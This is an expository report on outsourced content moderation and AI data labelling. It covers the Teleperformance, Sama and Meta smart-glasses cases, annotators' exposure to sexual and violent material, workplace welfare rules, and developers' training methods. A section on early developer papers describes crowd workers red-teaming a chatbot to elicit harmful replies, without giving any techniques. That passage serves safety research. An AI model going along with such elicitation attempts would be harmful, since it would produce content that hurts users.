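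Colombia's labour ministry opened an investigation within weeks, as TIME later reported. Its notice, dated 26 October, relied on the magazine's article. The ministry listed violations of the workers' rights to dignity, work and social security, and said the job had damaged their physical and psychological health. It was therefore using labour law, and did not object to the videos themselves. Edwin Palma Egea, a minister for labour relations, publicly invited workers and unions to send evidence. Teleperformance said it had not yet received official notification. The ministry does not seem to have published a finding.

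Teleperformance's share price then had its biggest fall in more than three decades. In November the company said it would stop moderating "highly egregious" content, meaning the most extreme posts, such as images of child abuse. *TikTok's moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that financial analysts praised the decision. The press, the ministry and the investors acted so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But only a small fraction of Teleperformance's more than 42,000 employees in Colombia moderated TikTok. A labour case about that group would hardly have required a change of policy in every country, whereas the falling share price affected the whole company.

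Bloomberg's reporters then found that Teleperformance's staff in Tunisia were still receiving the extreme content. About 500 people there worked for TikTok, and some reviewed child sexual abuse, cruelty to animals and other violent material. An AI system sorted videos into queues so the better-trained staff received the worst ones. TikTok required on-site therapists, and one person said some employees preferred the job to answering calls.

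The Tunisian contract had started around the summer of 2022, before the exposé, and covered videos from the Middle East and North Africa, so it was not Colombian work moved to escape the ministry. Teleperformance's finance chief, Olivier Rigaudy, said the company was honouring existing contracts, which typically last two to three years.

Rigaudy also explained why the pledge was hard to carry out. The company had 40 clients, each with 30 or 40 contracts, so it had to apply a definition of "highly egregious" to between 1,200 and 1,600 contracts. He said the meaning of the phrase depended on different cultures, laws and customers, which makes local law one of several complications in writing the company's policy.

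On 22 March 2023, Teleperformance (2023) announced that it would again offer moderation of all content. It said that until then it had kept its promise not to accept new contracts for the worst material. The company may therefore have turned away some business for four months, but the promise did not require it to stop work already under contract. It cited discussions with employees and shareholders, and reviews by some of its clients and two consultancies, Korn Ferry and Bureau Veritas. It said its moderators were proud of their work and felt well supported.

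The company's main argument for the reversal was that it should meet its clients' needs "in full", and it announced no change in the law that would explain the decision. Clients who want the service are not neutral judges of whether a vendor should provide it. The company probably also had a commercial reason, since a client that has to find a second vendor for its worst videos might give that vendor the rest of the work.

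### Meta, Sama and the smart glasses, 2026

The fourth case concerns AI training directly. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its Ray-Ban smart glasses in 2025, and Sama's annotators in Nairobi labelled footage from the glasses to train Meta's models to interpret what the cameras recorded. In late February 2026 the annotators told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that they had watched users having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that the annotators could see faces and personal documents, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs.

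Less than two months later, Meta ended its engagement with Sama's Nairobi office. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies there. *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (Kimani, 2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. The workers got six days' notice. According to Capital FM, Sama invoked section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs redundancies and has nothing to do with content.

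Meta said the contract ended because Sama "don't meet our standards", but declined to name them. Sama said it was surprised and had not heard of any failure beforehand. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out and enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

By then regulators had begun to ask questions. The British data protection authority wrote to Meta in early March. On 6 March The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, petitioned Kenya's data protection commissioner, asking whether Meta was unlawfully using the footage to train AI, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses footage investigated*. Mwakilishi's *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta AI Glasses Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations and individuals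 signed the petition. On 31 March the commissioner confirmed that an investigation was under way and promised to publish the findings, The Standard reported. No findings seem to have been published by early December. In the United States, a law firm filed a class action accusing Meta of falsely advertising the glasses as private.

Data protection law, unlike obscenity and employment law, protects the people in the footage. Even if an annotator is allowed to watch a film of a couple in their bedroom and doesn't mind doing so, the company could still have no lawful basis for showing it to her. This could seriously limit training data from wearable cameras. If the Kenyan commissioner found the processing unlawful, vendors there might have to stop labelling the footage, however good their counselling and however short their shifts. Section 37 of Kenya's cybercrime law also punishes transferring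 an intimate image of another person. Its wording fits this footage better than most of what annotators handle, but nobody seems to have invoked it.

Publicity is the most plausible cause, given the timing. Legal pressure could have contributed, since the commissioner confirmed the investigation only 16 days before the redundancy notices. But ending one contract would not resolve the complaints about past footage, and sending new footage to another vendor would not address the American claim that users didn't know people were watching. Meta could also be telling the truth about Sama's standards. If the standard in question was confidentiality, Meta and Wambalo would mainly be describing the same decision in different ways.

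Techweez reports that most of the 1,108 jobs depended on Meta, but only part of the work was for the glasses. The rest included ordinary images and speech. A scandal over one kind of content thus appears to have ended much labelling that nobody had objected to.

Sama was vulnerable to this because it had depended on Meta for so long. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) traces the relationship back to 2017 and cites TIME's report that when Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019, it accused him in a letter of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has little power to refuse the content that client sends, regardless of local law.

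### Where the work went

OpenAI does not name its vendors, so there is no public record of who labelled its violent and sexual text after Sama. OpenAI received Sama's last batch in March 2022 and still released ChatGPT that November with a filter that used Sama's labels. It later had plenty of other suppliers. In June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, OpenAI was phasing Scale out. It said Scale had met only a small fraction of its data needs (Fortune, 2025). None of this shows whether another vendor took on the illegal image categories, and OpenAI says it never wanted the worst of them.

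Business Insider, citing the Financial Times, reported that Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, would take over Sama's work moderating Facebook for Meta in the region. Crider said workers had told Foxglove that Majorel's base pay there was about half of Sama's and that its mental health support was inadequate. Majorel did not comment. Judge Ongaya later temporarily blocked the transfer. Kenyan courts could also reach Majorel, which suggests that Meta did not choose it to escape Kenyan law.

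Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* points out that Sama left content moderation after Cognizant, another large outsourcing firm, had done so. Teleperformance ended up staying, and TikTok already had a second vendor in Tunisia, Concentrix, sharing the work. A client with two vendors in the same city can lose one and still have workers who speak the local language.

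No report seems to identify who labels the smart-glasses footage now. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama planned to keep annotating data and evaluating AI models for other clients, but by November it was in liquidation. The moderators suing Sama may now find it harder to collect any damages, because a liquidated company often cannot pay what a court awards. According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab argues that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue their claims against a contractor.

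Sensitive work has continued in Kenya without Sama. In March 2026 Koebler found Kenyans still doing moderation, AI training and sex-chatbot work. Many people are willing to do it, partly because these jobs pay better than the alternatives. Vota describes an experiment in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly assigned 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training in Nairobi. Those given the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those given only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years. On this evidence the higher income depends on having the job, so an annotator who loses one has good reason to accept similar content at another vendor. When Sama told its OpenAI team that it wanted to protect them, they replied that they supported their families with this work.

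### How far the causes can be told apart

The table sets out the evidence for each possible cause. For Teleperformance it covers the original pledge and its withdrawal.

| Possible cause | Sama and OpenAI, 2022 | Sama leaves moderation, 2023 | Teleperformance, 2022–23 | Meta and Sama, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the labelling country | Nobody cited it | Pending lawsuit, not cited at the time | Labour inquiry came before the pledge | Data protection inquiry, not cited |
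| Law of the client country | Strong for the images, weak for the text | No sign | No sign | Class action over privacy claims, not cited |
| Worker welfare | Managers cited it, but kept the Facebook work | Possible, but disturbing video work continued | Possible for the pledge; existing work continued | No sign |
| Publicity | Strong | Plausible | Strong for the pledge | Strong |
| Commercial choice | Small contracts, easy to drop | Sama's stated reason | Share price for the pledge, clients' needs for the reversal | Meta cited Sama's standards |

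Publicity looks like the most consistent cause, but that is almost inevitable because these cases came to light through journalism. Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo with both the Facebook exposé and the OpenAI story. TIME's reporting also led to the Colombian inquiry, and Swedish reporters uncovered the glasses footage. The sample would not include a vendor that quietly dropped a client on legal advice, or one that refused the job before signing, as a cautious firm would normally do in response to an obscenity statute. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of how often local law prevents labelling.

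The four disputes also aren't independent of one another. Sama appears in three of them and Meta in two, and the exposé about Facebook may have influenced both of Sama's earlier exits. Two of the cases are mainly about moderating posts, where a client needs a decision on each video, and only indirectly about training data. Four is also a tiny number compared with the 1,200 or more contracts that Teleperformance alone was reviewing. Labelling contracts also end for reasons unrelated to content, as OpenAI's did with Scale AI.

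None of the four cases includes a measurement of what the developer lost. OpenAI's contracts ended eight months early, so it presumably received fewer labels from Sama than it had ordered, but it may have bought the rest elsewhere or decided it had enough. A researcher would need the developer's purchasing records and tests of the filter from before and after the contracts ended to tell these possibilities apart.

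Vendors' records of refused jobs would be even more useful. Sama introduced new rules for vetting sales after the image pilot, so it may have kept a list of the requests it turned down and why. If so, Sama's liquidator may now control that list.

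## What interviews, surveys and audits find annotators labelling

Vendors rarely publish the jobs they accept, let alone the ones they refuse, so most of what outsiders know about labelling queues comes from annotators. One reliable account of labelling sexual material for a vendor in Kenya or India is enough to show that obscenity law does not keep all such material away from vendors in that country. However, even many such accounts could not show how many vendors turned the work down.

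### Pornography and sexual chat in Kenya

In Kenya, Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day watching pornography and annotating every frame for an AI data-labelling company that Koebler does not name. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and says he stopped responding to nudity, which strained his marriage. Under section 37 of Kenya's cybercrime law, whoever sent him the films faced most of the legal risk.

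In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, a testimony that also draws on interviews with seven colleagues, Asia (2025) describes the second job he started after each shift. The advertisement was for a "text chat operator", but he ran three to five invented characters at a time and wrote romantic and sexual messages as each of them, for five cents a message. To earn $2 an hour, he had to send a message every 90 seconds. He could not skip or refuse a conversation.

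Section 181 of the Penal Code fits this second job better than it fits annotation, because he wrote the material himself and a company sold it. The company also supplied pornographic stickers, and sending one that showed a real person could fall under section 37. Texting Factory, one of the platforms he used, made applicants agree to deal with adult content.

It is less clear that the chats trained any AI. Asia suspects they did, because the platform recorded his messages, his speed and the phrases that kept customers engaged. He also wondered whether customers thought they had bought an AI companion. The company never told him. His suspicion is plausible, since a developer of companion chatbots would want this kind of record, but nobody seems to have shown that the messages were used to train one. The frame-by-frame job is better evidence about training data, and it resembles the account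 of MAE, the Kenyan annotator whose court claim describes a first day of nothing but sexual content.

Other disturbing work in Kenya is plainly lawful. Rojas reports that annotators sort thousands of crime-scene images to teach a model to write autopsy reports. Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association told her that this meant looking at dead bodies all day, with no mental health support.

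Moderators are exposed to CSAM even though it is banned. The Standard quotes medical reports in the Facebook moderators' case that list child sexual abuse and explicit sexual content among the things the moderators saw. The law can stop a company from deliberately collecting CSAM for a filter, but users can still upload it, and a person or program has to check a file before anyone knows what it is.

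### Pornography and violence in India

Women in Indian towns and villages each annotate about 800 videos a day, many showing pornography, sexual assault, child abuse or graphic violence, according to The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, which relies on reporting by The Guardian and others. In an eight-hour day, that would leave about 36 seconds per video. In 2023, moderators in Hyderabad were reviewing sexual and violent images for less than £8 a day, according to Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, which also relies on a Guardian report.

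On a literal reading of India's ban on transmitting explicit material, a vendor could commit an offence every time it sends an annotator a video, which is dozens of times a day for each annotator. The women only receive the videos, but they can be liable themselves when the videos show child abuse, especially if they fail to report a file.

Confidentiality agreements make this worse. The Week describes strict agreements that often bar annotators from discussing the content even with family, under threat of dismissal or legal action. Such agreements should not stop an annotator from reporting content to the police, but a woman working alone at home may not know that. Reporting may be her safest course under criminal law, yet look to her like a breach of contract.

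BehanBox reports that Indian data workers also have little idea who will use the finished product. An annotator who doesn't know whether she is training a safety filter or a pornography recommender would find it hard to rely on the public-good exception in India's obscenity law.

### Equidem's interviews in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines

The largest set of interviews is in *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for which the human rights organization Equidem spoke to 113 data labellers and content moderators. Equidem's own summary lists four countries, including Ghana. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* reports that the interviews took place between August and October 2024, and that 42 of the workers were at vendors for Meta, 24 at vendors for TikTok's owner ByteDance and 17 at vendors for OpenAI.

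One of Equidem's investigators, writing for IHRB, describes the material as violent and sexually explicit. A moderator in Colombia told the organization that he handled 700 to 1,000 cases a shift and had 7 to 12 seconds for each. These figures are not quite consistent. A thousand cases at 12 seconds each would take three hours and 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would allow 29 to 41 seconds a case. The 7 to 12 seconds may be a target for one step of the job, or the queue may sometimes be empty. The daily total is probably more reliable, because it is similar to the Indian one.

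Du and Okolo cite Equidem's count of 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. One worker may account for several incidents, so the share of workers harmed could be below 79%. The count is also of little use for judging how harm varies with exposure, because the incidents range from irritability to PTSD and are not broken down by what the workers had watched.

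There is more evidence of distress among data workers in the Philippines than of what caused it. In a 2025 Tech Global Institute report on India and the Philippines, cited by the Social Science Research Council, data workers in Manila describe nightmares, breakdowns and suicide attempts. Philippine obscenity law probably lets vendors show their staff explicit material, so the country is a poor test of whether law keeps such material out of annotation work.

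Equidem sent its findings to the companies. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and ByteDance did not reply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*. Meta said it requires vendors to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock, and Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline. Meta and Remotasks defended how vendors treat workers, and a company would be unlikely to pay for round-the-clock counsellors if the material workers label were harmless. OpenAI's denial is broader and harder to assess, because outsiders cannot repeat its investigation.

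The table sets these accounts beside the law on the same material.

| Country | What workers describe | Local law on that material | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Pornographic video, annotated by frame | Possible offence for whoever transfers it | One annotator, in Koebler |
| Kenya | Writing sexual messages for customers | Possible offence for writer and company | Asia and seven colleagues |
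| Kenya | Crime-scene photographs | No content ban; general safety duty | One annotator, in Rojas |
| India | Pornography and sexual assault | Offence to transmit, not to view | Press reports, in The Week |
| India | Child abuse | Offence to transmit, browse or download | Press reports, in The Week |
| Colombia, Kenya, Philippines | Violent and sexually explicit posts | Varies; viewing adult material is lawful in Kenya and the Philippines | Equidem's interviews |

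Annotators in Kenya and India label material that local law makes risky for their vendors, so the statutes there do not work as a ban. But these accounts cannot rule out that the statutes make such work rarer or more expensive.

### Disturbing content in rich countries

People in the United States and Europe also label disturbing content. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design labelling tasks for online platforms, 22 of them in the United States. Seventeen had posted tasks with hate speech, 11 with harassment or bullying and nine with violent or graphic content. Nine had asked workers to write prompts intended to make a model misbehave. Platforms can pass such tasks to workers in many countries, so the designers' location doesn't show where the workers were.

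A companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), does include workers in rich countries. Qian, Suh and colleagues held hour-long design sessions with 11 platform workers, 15 task designers and three platform staff in the United States, Britain and the European Union. One worker thought it almost impossible to avoid explicit content on the platforms. Another said she would never accept a task about sexual exploitation, which suggests she could refuse one.

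Staff in European moderation offices are typically migrants, according to an article from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the article, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says their contracts are non-disclosure agreements in disguise. Moderators whose visas depend on their employer have another reason to keep quiet. These pressures may partly explain the shortage of European testimony.

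American and Kenyan workers both describe sexual material. If strict obscenity laws pushed this work towards permissive countries, one would expect only the Americans to do it. Wages and the supply of willing workers explain the pattern better than criminal law does, although nobody has counted how much explicit material workers in each country handle.

### Whom the researchers could reach

Most of the African evidence comes through unions and campaigning organizations, the obvious place to find annotators willing to talk. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers on pay and conditions, assessed Sama for a second time. Sama agreed to take part but did not grant access to its sites or approve a survey of all its staff, so Fairwork found workers through unions, scholars and a public call on social media. It chose 32 of them, giving priority to people who were still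 at Sama or had recently left.

Fairwork gave Sama three out of ten, down from five in 2023. One of the three points was for safe working conditions, which Sama earned after revising its safety policy to cover the risks of particular tasks and its illness policy to cover mental health. Fairwork's standard for that point includes telling workers about risks such as violent content before they accept a job. Four months after Fairwork finalised the score, Sama's annotators complained about the intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, which they said they could not safely refuse to label. If they were right, the revised safety policy did not protect the annotators working on that footage.

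Fairwork was mainly looking at employment conditions. The three workers it profiles talk about targets, debt, monitoring and contract renewals, but say nothing about what is in the images. Even good auditors can miss the content almost entirely when they are auditing employment conditions.

GIZ's evidence comes less directly from the people who do the labelling. GIZ and its research partner interviewed 38 experts and held one online consultation each on Africa, South-East Asia and South Asia. Some of the experts were former moderators, but others were academics, lawyers and campaigners. GIZ's account of targets and surveillance relies heavily on Equidem's report, so the agreement between the two reports on these points adds little confirmation.

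The same people also appear in several of these publications. GIZ's list of experts includes Kanyugi, whom Rojas quotes, and the former moderators Kauna Malgwi and Mophat Okinyi. Malgwi and Okinyi have also written for the Data Workers' Inquiry, which published Asia's testimony, and they co-wrote an audit of moderators' contracts. Asia and Kanyugi belong to the same association. Half a dozen publications may therefore contain far fewer independent witnesses than a reader would assume, though this doesn't make the accounts less true.

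People who join a campaign have probably had worse experiences than those who didn't, so their accounts are a bad guide to how common harm is. They are a much better guide to whether Kenyan annotators ever label pornography, because that requires only some of the witnesses to be honest and accurate. Confidentiality agreements bias the evidence the other way by hiding cases.

A bigger problem is that many of these people moderated posts rather than labelling data for AI models. At least 66 of Equidem's 113 interviewees worked at vendors for Meta or ByteDance, and most of those were probably moderators. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024), a report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, covers explicit sexual material, child sexual abuse and ethnic cleansing, but it too is about social media. Moderators' decisions help train filters, but moderators have to deal with whatever users upload, while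 developers choose what to send for annotation and could leave out the worst material. Moderators' accounts therefore show what vendors in a country are prepared to handle, and only indirectly what models learn from.

### What the contracts say

Documents avoid some of these problems, and some workers have obtained them using the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Vendors with European offices have to follow this law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria use this right against Sama and Teleperformance. Both vendors first replied that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not. After months of follow-up, four of the five had a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also had their non-disclosure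 agreements.

None of the documents names the type of content the worker would see. One Teleperformance moderator's official title was "Swahili customer service representative", and he was told when he was hired that he would only translate text. Sama gave one moderator a job description that refers to assisting "our community" and to reports of potentially abusive content, but not to violence, sex or psychological risk. Teleperformance's contracts also let managers change a worker's duties at their discretion.

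Five people are far too few to represent an industry, and all of those whose work the study describes did moderation or customer service. But the companies supplied the documents, so the usual doubts about memory and motive don't apply. The vagueness also has a legal effect, because an annotator who receives a queue of pornography cannot easily argue that it falls outside her job if the contract never defined the job. The vendor can switch her from labelling street scenes to labelling sexual assault without renegotiating the contract.

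### How welfare rules work inside a task

A content warning is the simplest welfare rule. It appears before the task so that the worker can decide whether to start. Some warnings give little detail. One designer told Qian and Shaw's team that an accurate task description was enough, and another listed keywords such as "toxicity". Others mentioned "sensitive or controversial" material without saying what it was. A few named hate speech or warned that the task could cause fear and depression.

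A warning only helps if the worker can act on it, so opt-outs matter more. Asia had no opt-out. Some designers let workers decline at the start without penalty. One let them leave at any time, but anyone who left early lost the payment. A worker who felt ill after labelling 90 of 100 hateful comments would have to label the last ten or earn nothing. Paying for each finished comment would remove most of that pressure at little cost.

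Filters act earlier, by hiding a class of tasks from workers who don't want them. Platforms can offer one switch for all "sensitive" content or separate switches for subjects such as racism and self-harm. A single switch is easy to build but hides a lot of harmless work. Some workers prefer to judge each task by its warning because they need the income. Separate switches require somebody to classify every task correctly, which a platform employee told Qian and colleagues was the main obstacle.

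Rotation moves people between disturbing and harmless queues. Privacy International reports that wellness coaches in Hyderabad moved distressed moderators to a less sensitive queue until they felt better, and apparently did little else. This kind of rotation starts only after someone is unwell. GIZ recommends a stricter version, in which employers grade each task as low, medium or high risk and move people out of the high-risk queues on a fixed schedule.

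GIZ also wants daily or weekly exposure caps for each grade. If a cap limited only hours and not the number of items, a vendor could obey it and still show an annotator five times as many videos by raising the target. She sees 100 videos in an hour at 36 seconds each, and more than 500 at seven seconds each.

Counselling doesn't change what workers have to label, and it takes time away from labelling. Participants told GIZ that in Indonesia, wellness breaks either count against a worker's productivity or have to be made up in unpaid overtime. Some of Equidem's interviewees said that supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of such breaks a week, which is about 3% of a 45-hour week. According to Altiorem, bonuses can make up 70% of pay, so a worker who misses her target while talking to a counsellor may lose most of her income. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that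 wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count them as working time.

Confidentiality clauses can undermine rules meant to protect workers' welfare. The agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered from Sama last for five years after the job ends, cover information about employees and company operations, and let Sama seek a court order against anyone who breaks them. According to GIZ's consultation in Africa, managers often interpret such clauses as a ban on discussing distress, even with colleagues. One worker, Asia, felt unable to tell his wife what he did at night, so he told her he was fixing servers.

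Most of these rules change who labels the material or how much of it one person sees, but the developer still gets its labels. Experiments can test whether replacement annotators label the material differently.

### Why task designers leave warnings out

Warnings are often missing or vague, even though they take almost no effort to write. This is partly because nobody is clearly required to provide them. The designers Qian and colleagues interviewed had few common standards and mostly relied on their own sense of what workers could stand. One assumed that people who spend their days online had already seen such content. Another worked with colleagues to agree on a threshold for each kind of content. Both were guessing how strangers would react, and the designers rarely asked workers first.

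Designers also worry about losing participants. If a designer needs 500 completed responses and 40% of the people who open the task leave after reading a blunt warning, about 833 people have to open it, and the study takes longer. One designer in the co-design sessions predicted that most workers would use a filter for sensitive content if they had one, and that researchers might then run short of participants. This is a poor argument against filters, because it assumes that most of the current workers would rather not see the material.

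Designers had a more reasonable worry, that a detailed warning would harm the quality of the data by influencing the answers or leaving an unrepresentative group of workers. An unrepresentative group could matter a good deal for preference data, because a model trained only on the judgments of people who don't mind racist jokes may learn an unusual idea of what is acceptable. But warnings might also improve the data. One designer had the impression that workers gave more short, vague answers after an inadequate warning, possibly because they were upset and wanted to finish. The study didn't measure this effect.

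Designers seldom find out when they have misjudged a task. Many did not ask workers for comments, and one stopped asking because he thought people exaggerated their complaints. Another found out only when a worker wrote that the content had given him PTSD. Platforms have some interest in better warnings, partly to protect themselves. One platform employee said that asking workers to opt in "gives the company or the employer some cover".

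These designers worked mainly with platforms, where workers can skip a task. A vendor's office in Nairobi or Hyderabad has less reason to worry that a warning will drive people away, because managers assign the tasks. But the cost of letting annotators act on the warning does deter the vendor. Every annotator who declines a violent batch needs other work or sits idle on full pay, and the vendor still owes the client the labels by the same date.

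## What developers' own papers say about annotators and about AI labelling

Developers choose the content to be labelled and can ask their vendors where the annotators work, so they know more about a labelling job than most annotators do. Their research papers, and the system cards they publish to describe a new model's training and safety, should therefore be the best record of who labelled what. The early papers came fairly close to being that record. Later documents contain less about annotators and more about methods for labelling data with a model.

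### Early papers, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI surveyed the people who ranked summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and found a range of nationalities, though they were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives their nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American and smaller shares of other nationalities.

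Fewer than 20 people seem to have answered, so 22% means about four of them. The table also gives their nationality, which is weak evidence of where they worked. Bangladesh's broad pornography ban applied to any explicit text the four Bangladeshis stored if they worked in Dhaka, but not if they lived in Toronto. OpenAI did not keep all such text from the contractors, since its labelling form asked them to mark answers that contained sexual or violent content.

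The legal constraint in the paper concerns hiring. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many groups, but said it could not, for legal reasons, choose contractors by demographic group. It instead asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

Anthropic was much more specific about its workers' location and welfare. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowd workers, all based in the United States, made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also produced preference data.

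Anthropic asked trust and safety professionals how to protect these workers and adopted much of their advice. It warned the workers about the content and let them choose their own topics. It considered reviewing other people's conversations riskier, so it gave that job to a small group from Upwork. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour and could preview a conversation and skip it. They rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. That average comes from 49 responses by 15 people who could decline conversations, so it can't be used to judge how Sama's staff in Nairobi felt.

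Workers' freedom to choose topics probably affected the data. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so if they found a subject too unpleasant, the dataset would contain few attacks about it. A voluntary welfare rule in the client country can therefore leave the same kind of gap as an obscenity law abroad. Ganguli and colleagues mapped the attacks by theme, but the topics workers avoided can't be identified from that map.

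### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, one of which concerns annotators. A company earns that point by stating annotators' pay, naming any country where at least a quarter of them work, and describing their protections. A company that admits it doesn't know these things also gets the point.

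Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the files behind its Foundation Model Transparency Index, records "Not disclosed" for the sources of o3's human-made data, the annotators' instructions, location and pay, and the sources of synthetic data. In its system card, OpenAI said only that human trainers and researchers had provided some of the data.

Anthropic did not earn the point either, but it disclosed more. According to the Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, workers on data platforms choose between the model's answers, evaluate its safety and test it with attacks. The platforms must follow Anthropic's wellbeing standards "regardless of location". The card doesn't state the workers' pay or countries, and Anthropic treats further details about its human data sources as proprietary. The journalist Rojas obtained Anthropic's minimum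 rate of $16 an hour.

The format has changed little since then. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers crowd workers in less than a page and mentions the same three kinds of work. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also has a short section on crowd workers.

Google publishes minimum wellness standards for suppliers whose staff review graphic, violent or sexual content, and tells those suppliers to obey all applicable laws. The standards are for content moderation, so they may not cover a vendor whose annotators rank Gemini's answers.

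These policies limit exposure to protect workers' wellbeing and apply the same minimum everywhere. They include local law only as a general duty to comply. If a vendor in Hyderabad refused explicit work because of legal advice, it would be following Google's standards, and nobody outside the two companies would learn of the refusal.

Wan and colleagues found that the 13 companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they acquire data. OpenAI scored 8%, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. IBM earned every point for data, which suggests that better disclosure is possible, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to hide about chatbots.

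Since January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover the types of labels and any use of synthetic data, but developers don't have to say where annotators work, so even a detailed summary could omit the country where the labelling was done. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes Anthropic's summary and argues that companies should follow the spirit of the law instead of doing the minimum to comply.

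### The erotica that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for users who had proved they were adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The plan could have been a good test of whether obscenity law limits labelling, because people or models would have had to judge which erotic answers were acceptable.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult-content feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Investors had seen xAI's Grok generate illegal images of children, and OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time, Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports. OpenAI told reporters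 it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot, and Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) says the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats first. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

None of these reasons concerns annotators or the law where they work. It is unclear who, if anyone, ranked erotic answers for the project. But the decision suggests another explanation for gaps in preference data on sex. A developer that won't sell erotica has little reason to order rankings of it, so the gap would exist even if every vendor in Kenya and India would do the work.

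xAI does sell a "spicy" mode, and there is some evidence about who worked on it. In September 2025 Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, 12 of whom said they had encountered sexually explicit material in their work on Grok. xAI employed many of its annotators directly, as "AI tutors", so it may not have needed a vendor to accept the job.

### How a model takes over the ranking

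In AI labelling, a developer writes the rule and a model applies it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the best-known method in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic. The method's first stage teaches a chatbot to correct itself.

Suppose a user asks for a message that will frighten an ex-partner, and a model trained only to be helpful writes one. The developer's program then shows the model its answer and a written principle, such as not to help anyone threaten people, and asks it to criticise the answer. The model responds that the message is a threat. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model declines the user's request and suggests a calm way to end contact. The developer collects many of these rewritten answers and trains the model on them.

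The second stage replaces the annotator who picks A or B. The retrained model writes two answers to each request, and another model estimates the probability that each one better fits a given principle. If it gives B a probability of 0.8, that number replaces a person's choice in the dataset. A preference model, which does the same job as the reward model in ordinary training, learns from these estimates, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

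Anthropic still uses this approach, but with different principles. The original list had 16 short principles, while the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 is a long document that explains its reasons. The company says Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers.

OpenAI's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks a policy into small statements that a model can check one at a time. The method starts from the instructions that researchers already write for annotators. Under a simplified instruction for requests that the chatbot should firmly refuse, annotators give a score of 7 to a short apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot comply. They deduct a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and give a 1 to any answer with disallowed content.

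A model can check such features in place of a person. It estimates the probability, f, that each statement about an answer is true, and the developer gives each statement a weight, w. The total reward is

R = r + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. As an invented example, suppose that disallowed content has a weight of −4, an apology +1 and a judgemental tone −1. The frightening message is what the user wanted, so r is 2, but its total is 2 − 4 = −2. A polite refusal with an r of 0.5 gets 1.5, and a preachy one gets 0.5. The chatbot learns to refuse politely. In practice, the developer fits the weights to sample answers so that the totals put them in the order the policy requires.

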